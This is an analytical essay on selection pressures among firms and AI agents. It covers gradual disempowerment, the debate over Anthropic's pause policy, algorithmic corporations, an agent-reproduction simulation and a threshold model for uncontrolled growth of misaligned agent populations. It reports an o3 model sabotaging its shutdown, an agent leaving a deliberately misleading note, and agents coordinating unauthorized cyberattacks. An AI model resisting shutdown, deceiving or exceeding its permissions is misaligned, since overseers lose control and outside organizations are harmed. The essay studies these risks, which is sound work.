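Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think organizations will take much longer to rearrange their work around it. Hannan and Freeman's eight constraints also give reasons to expect this delay, though the three do not base their argument on them. A regulated company, for example, may have to show that a qualified person approved a decision.

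Inertia slows adaptation in existing firms, but it doesn't stop a founder from starting a firm without the old departments. In Hannan and Freeman's theory, newcomers are more likely to replace incumbents that adapt slowly. The startups that Bena and colleagues counted are consistent with an early stage of this process, and Crouzet and colleagues found that young firms gain most on old ones when a technology changes how people have to work. But newcomers need customers who trust them, and in banking or medicine they also need licences. Inertia among regulators and customers may therefore protect human oversight for longer than inertia inside firms does.

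AI might also make firms less inert, which would undermine the theory's premise. The hypothetical firm whose ten departments each spent three months reorganizing missed 18 extra opportunities. If AI agents ran the departments and could adopt new procedures in two weeks, that number would drop to about 3. An AI agent doesn't defend its budget out of habit or need months to learn a colleague's job. But a firm run by many interacting AI systems could be very opaque, and in Hannan, Pólos and Carroll's model, opacity leads managers into ill-judged reorganizations. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

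If firms were more flexible than Hannan and Freeman's theory assumes, that would weaken their theory but not the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Existing firms could then hand control to AI before newcomers replaced them, and in the illustration firms switched faster than they were replaced. Flexibility would help people stay in charge only if firms also used it to take control back.

### Conflict and correction

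In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people who see a threat usually organize against it. He points out that expectations alone can have large effects. For example, depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise set off conflict well before AI can replace most workers. Some countries might then adopt AI and others refuse, and a trend that looked steady could stop or reverse.

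The objection is correct that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about strikes, parties or protest movements as causes that could change the outcome. But the paper does consider whether the state and culture could correct the economy, and it argues that correction depends on the same human participation that AI removes. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less need of its citizens' goodwill, and one with automated police has less to fear from protest. Companies can meanwhile spend their AI profits on lobbying. Even a successful correction may only move the problem from the economy to the state, because people whose work no longer earns a living would come to depend on state support, and the state faces its own pressure to automate.

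This reply is strong for the later stages but weak for the early ones, when firms still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Jedlička's objection therefore matters most for timing. People could change the course of events if they act while they still have this leverage, so the gradual scenario requires that their opposition come too late or achieve too little. Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe intervention is still possible.

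### Restraint by one firm and rules for all

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI developer Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is a selection argument because it assumes that restraint mainly reduces the influence of whoever exercises it.

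Critics see the same decision as a cause of the race. The Next Web reported in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026) that a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision. The criticism has force because a leading developer is a large part of its rivals' environment, so they have to move faster when it speeds up. But the criticism does not show that a pause by Anthropic alone would have slowed its rivals.

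Both sides' arguments point towards rules that bind every developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first wanted transparency laws, which would give governments the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this naive, given Amodei's own estimate that powerful AI was one or two years away. He still opposes a general pause, but in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) he went much further than transparency, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

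A common rule reduces the reward for going without oversight. If it cut the growth advantage of unsupervised firms in the illustration from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the supervised share after ten years would be about 45 per cent instead of 28, provided no firms switched. Making firms pay for the risks they impose on others, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends, would have a similar effect. Rules can also protect the firms that already dominate an industry, because newcomers find it harder to afford compliance. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

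How widely the rules apply matters as much as how strict they are. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, people may end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies. Amodei's proposal covers only the companies that develop the most advanced models. It could delay better substitutes for human judgement, but a bank or a retailer could still take people out of its decisions.

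## AI agents as a population under selection

Some writers treat AI agents, rather than the firms that use them, as the population under selection, and expect the agents that last and multiply to differ from the ones people would have chosen. In the geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1970 formulation, selection requires that the members of a population vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits lead to more survival or more offspring than others.

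Selection changes the makeup of the next generation only if copies inherit their originals' traits. Suppose half of a company's agents are cautious and half are hasty, and the company replaces them all with copies, making twice as many copies of each hasty agent as of each cautious one. If every copy matches its original, two-thirds of the next generation is hasty. If each copy is equally likely to be cautious or hasty, whatever its original was, about half is hasty and the company's preference has no effect. If half the copies match their originals and the other half are random, about 58 per cent are hasty.

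### Whether organizations inherit anything

Hannan and Freeman conceded that organizations fit this picture badly, because organizational forms have no genes and a new organization often has no clear parent. But an organization can also live indefinitely, and so contribute to the future "directly, by persisting". A bakery that keeps the same ovens and hours for forty years carries its traits forward, so structural inertia preserves traits in organizations as heredity does in animals. That is enough for deaths and foundings to change the mix of organizations, but not for improvements to build on each other over many generations.

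In 2009 the philosophers of biology Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued that organizational ecology is not a Darwinian theory. They objected to its definition of a population as the set of organizations that share a form. Under this definition, a bakery that invents a new form leaves the population, so the population can never evolve. Biologists instead group animals by descent and by interactions such as mating, so a species can change greatly and remain one lineage. Reydon and Scholz concluded that organizational populations in general cannot take part in evolution. *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz’s Critique* (Dollimore, 2013) summarizes and answers their argument.

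Dollimore accepts their objection to the definition but calls the theory incomplete rather than non-Darwinian, because it lacks an account of how knowledge passes from one organization to another. She supplies one by borrowing the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which are copied, and interactors, which interact with the environment and survive or fail. In animals, the replicators are genes and the interactors are organisms, and in business they could be routines and the firms that use them. For example, a baker who leaves to open her own shop takes the recipes and the overnight schedule with her. In a second article, Dollimore (2013) describes routines passing in this way from parent companies to spin-offs. Adaptation can then contribute to selection, because a firm can pass on even the routines it learns late in life.

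Reydon and Scholz were not persuaded that selection among organizations is Darwinian. The dispute matters little for Hannan and Freeman's main claim, which does not depend on calling the process Darwinian, but it matters much more for the claim that competition will gradually shape the character of AI agents, because such gradual change requires traits to accumulate.

### Exact copies and an unclear unit

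Unlike organizations, AI agents have inheritance. A developer can copy a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds) without error, as often as computing power allows, along with its instructions and stored memories. A developer can also merge two models, retrain one or delete it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires, so a retired model could return unchanged, unlike a firm that has closed.

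The members of a population of AI agents are hard to define. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat this as a legal problem, because after an accident a court has to know which AI caused it. They imagine an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, consults another company's model and gives small jobs to cheap, short-lived models. Over time, a developer might also replace an agent's weights, instructions and memory one after another until nothing of the original remains.

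The members of the population could be models, instances (single running copies), personas (the characters that a set of instructions describes) or the firms that use them, and the choice affects what selection favours. For example, customers may like a model whose instances stop as soon as they finish their task, and run more copies of it. The trait then helps the model spread even though it shortens each instance's life. If a customer moves the same instructions to a rival's model, the persona survives but the original model has fewer running copies.

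Some evidence suggests that models behave differently depending on where the instructions draw this boundary. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that no other copy of them existed. These results may reflect a stable tendency to protect copies, but they may equally reflect how people write about death, which models learn from their training text.

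### Corporations that AIs would run

Arbel and colleagues propose to settle the question by law, through "algorithmic corporations" that humans would own and AIs would run. Such a corporation could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its managing AI would hold a digital key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The law would treat anything an AI did with those credentials as the corporation's own act, so a court would not have to work out how many AIs took part.

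They expect these corporations to become units with coherent goals, partly through incentives. An AI can achieve nothing without money and computing power, so a manager has good reason to share control only with AIs that pursue the same goals. Managers will sometimes misjudge another AI's goals. If two AIs with conflicting goals control the same assets, each has reason to spend them before the other does, and the corporation soon cannot pay for the computing power its managers run on. Over time, this selection leaves only corporations whose AIs work towards the same ends. Users also learn which models manage well, and developers build more like them, so the successful traits spread.

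This resembles Hannan and Freeman's argument that selection favours reliable and accountable organizations, although Arbel and colleagues appeal to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction". It has a similar limit, because a corporation whose AIs all pursue one harmful goal could outlast one whose AIs disagree over several good ones. Arbel and colleagues rely on liability to prevent this, because a corporation that harms someone would have to pay damages out of the resources its AIs need. Liability deters only harms that victims notice and can prove. Owners would normally risk no more than they had invested, though courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

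Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt the proposal voluntarily, so they also suggest requiring businesses to check an AI agent's corporate credentials before dealing with it. Without such a rule, an agent whose corporation had run out of money might keep operating outside the system.

Rich corporations under AI management could also speed up gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits of automation will go to someone anyway, quite possibly to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax algorithmic corporations and redistribute the money. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, or let a corporation grow only as it established a record of trustworthy conduct. This is a reasonable answer about who gets the money, but it assumes that citizens will keep enough political influence to impose these measures. Kulveit and colleagues fear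 that citizens will lose that influence once the economy no longer needs their work.

### Selfish AIs or domesticated ones

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case that selection will give AIs dangerous traits in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions because developers build many different systems, new systems take over features of successful ones, and companies and armies keep whatever performs best. Under competitive pressure, these organizations give AIs increasing autonomy and tolerate deception or power-seeking where it brings results. Hendrycks used "selfish" to describe AIs that behave in ways that spread their own traits at the expense of others, without implying that they have feelings or bad intentions. For example, an AI that is hard to switch off will, other things being equal, outlast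 one that is easy to switch off.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this argument overlooks who does the selecting. They regard evolution as less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct more of it. Wolves became dogs because people kept and bred the animals that suited them, often the docile ones. Developers and buyers likewise choose AIs with a purpose in mind, so even fierce competition can favor obedient AIs if customers pay for obedience.

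Domestication works best on traits that the breeder can see. A company can easily check whether an agent finished a job and what it cost, but it may never learn that the agent took an improper shortcut or left a failure out of its report. Buyers would then be selecting for the appearance of obedience. Breeders also select for what suits them, even if it harms others. People have bred fighting dogs, and a firm might want an agent that misleads its competitors. Boudry and Friederich show that competition need not produce selfish AIs, but their comparison with domestication is less reassuring about hidden traits or harm to people other than the customer.

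Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing among themselves. The danger therefore depends largely on whether people keep control of how AIs are copied. Algorithmic corporations would be a borderline case, because a human could dissolve one but its AIs would decide which other AIs to start. Arbel and colleagues expect selection in these corporations to favour AIs whose goals centre on their own corporation. They welcome this because it makes the AIs responsive to fines, but it is also a mild form of the selfishness that worried Hendrycks.

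### An experiment with agents that reproduce

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents reproduce without supervision. Researchers at the Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin placed 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid with scattered food. A separate instance of the same language model chose each agent's moves. An agent lived for at most 100 time steps and died earlier if it ran out of energy. It could give energy to its neighbours or steal from them, send messages, leave written notes for others to find, and spend energy to produce a child. The child inherited its parent's personality, a set of scores between −1 and 1 for traits such as agreeableness and dominance. Each score had a 50% chance of a small random change.

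The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, or more than sixteen lifespans. When the instructions urged agents to be creative, populations lasted 108 steps, barely longer than one lifespan. Those agents wrote almost twice as many notes each (9.6 against 5.3) but gathered little food and rarely had children. A goal that appeals to a designer can therefore cause a population that has to sustain itself to die out.

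Populations with plentiful food and a longer memory lasted an average of only 419 steps, and their groups fought over territory more than any others. The researchers changed food and memory together, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of food alone. A longer memory with scarce food had already cut the average to 755 steps. Each version was run only five times, so some of these differences may also be due to chance.

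Theft and deception were rare in every version, and sharing was common. In one exception, an agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south and, according to its recorded reasoning, did so to mislead the others. The researchers attribute the general friendliness to how developers train language models. That fits Boudry and Friederich's view, since traits that people had selected persisted among agents reproducing on their own. But it is a weak test, because the underlying model stayed the same and only the personality scores could evolve. The simulator also fixed the rules of mutation and survival in advance, and the main analysis does not measure whether the inherited personalities shifted over generations. The experiment therefore cannot show whether selection favoured selfish or generous agents.

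Agents also inherited information through written notes, which worked much like the routines in Dollimore's account. They revised and combined notes by agents long dead, and in the standard version the longest chain of descent averaged 175 notes. Another AI model traced these chains and labelled the agents' behaviour, so those findings are less certain than the population lifetimes. Populations did not need the notes to survive. They lasted longest, 2,251 steps on average, when agents could write notes but not read them, perhaps because each agent had less information to process.

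### How large a population must be to grow

In TerraLingua the researchers supplied the world in which agents multiplied. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a population of misaligned agents (agents pursuing goals their developers did not intend) could keep growing outside anyone's control. Their equation is

τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ].

A population of N active agents makes joint attempts to add members, each lasting a time τ on average. An attempt succeeds with probability p(N), which depends on how many agents take part. A success adds an average of κ new members for each existing one. Over the same time τ, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because people shut them down.

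The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If κ is 2 and μ is 0.4, it grows only if more than 20 per cent of attempts succeed. If each agent worked alone, its chance of success would not depend on N, so either all populations would grow or all would shrink, whatever their size. When agents cooperate, a large group can succeed more than 20 per cent of the time even if a small group of the same agents cannot.

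To find the size at which this happens, Crawley and Tanaka assume that

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents and β measures how much cooperation helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the group lowers its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent. Even this small gain is enough to put the threshold at about 463 agents. With the values of κ and μ above, a group of 16 would at first shrink by about a fifth per interval, while a group of 1,000 would grow by about 4 per cent.

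Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect. The term is named after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that safety tests on a few agents cannot rule out growth in a larger population of the same agents.

The threshold is very sensitive to β, which nobody knows well. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software security test and got values between 0.025 and 0.069. Across that range, the threshold in the example falls from about 1,780 agents to about 90. Each fit rests on three data points, and the test did not measure whether agents could add members to a population. Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a check that the model is consistent with the data. The equation gives researchers a reason to look for a threshold, but they cannot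 yet use it to locate one.

Crawley and Tanaka do not cite organizational ecology, but their model resembles density dependence in that additional members help at first. Unlike density dependence, their main equation has no crowding effect to reverse this later. As N rises, p(N) approaches 1 and growth continues without limit, which Crawley and Tanaka say can hold only while resources last. They also work out a version in which members of very large groups interfere with one another. With the same success rate and β, the population in this version grows only if it has between about 760 and 2,610 agents.

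The model assumes that the mix of agents stays the same, so it describes growth but not selection. Comparing two populations shows how selection could work. If one loses 30 per cent of its members per interval, the other loses 40 per cent, and nothing else differs, the first has a threshold of about 80 agents and the second a threshold of 463. Populations that are harder to shut down would therefore be the most likely to start growing, as would follow from Hendrycks's argument once people no longer control the copying. If defenders can raise losses to 50 per cent, however, the threshold rises to about 2,900.

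### What has happened outside simulations

Takeoff, meaning self-sustaining growth of this kind, is a prediction. Crawley and Tanaka write that nobody has observed it, and they do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. People have observed its separate ingredients: AI agents can carry out real cyberattacks, groups of agents do better than single agents on some tasks, and agents have pursued unintended goals together. All three came together in an incident that OpenAI and the evaluation group METR described in August 2026. Agents at OpenAI set up a message board, shared their findings on it and coordinated unauthorized attacks on other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

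Crawley and Tanaka count an already running AI system as a new member once it joins such a group, and they cite the incident as an example. By their definition, agents have already added members to a population without permission. There is no evidence that the group could have replaced its losses and kept growing.

Humans already control large populations of agents. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to close this gap by gradually enlarging groups in controlled environments and measuring how success changes with size. Developers would have to repeat the measurements for every new generation of models, because more capable agents can pass the threshold in smaller groups.
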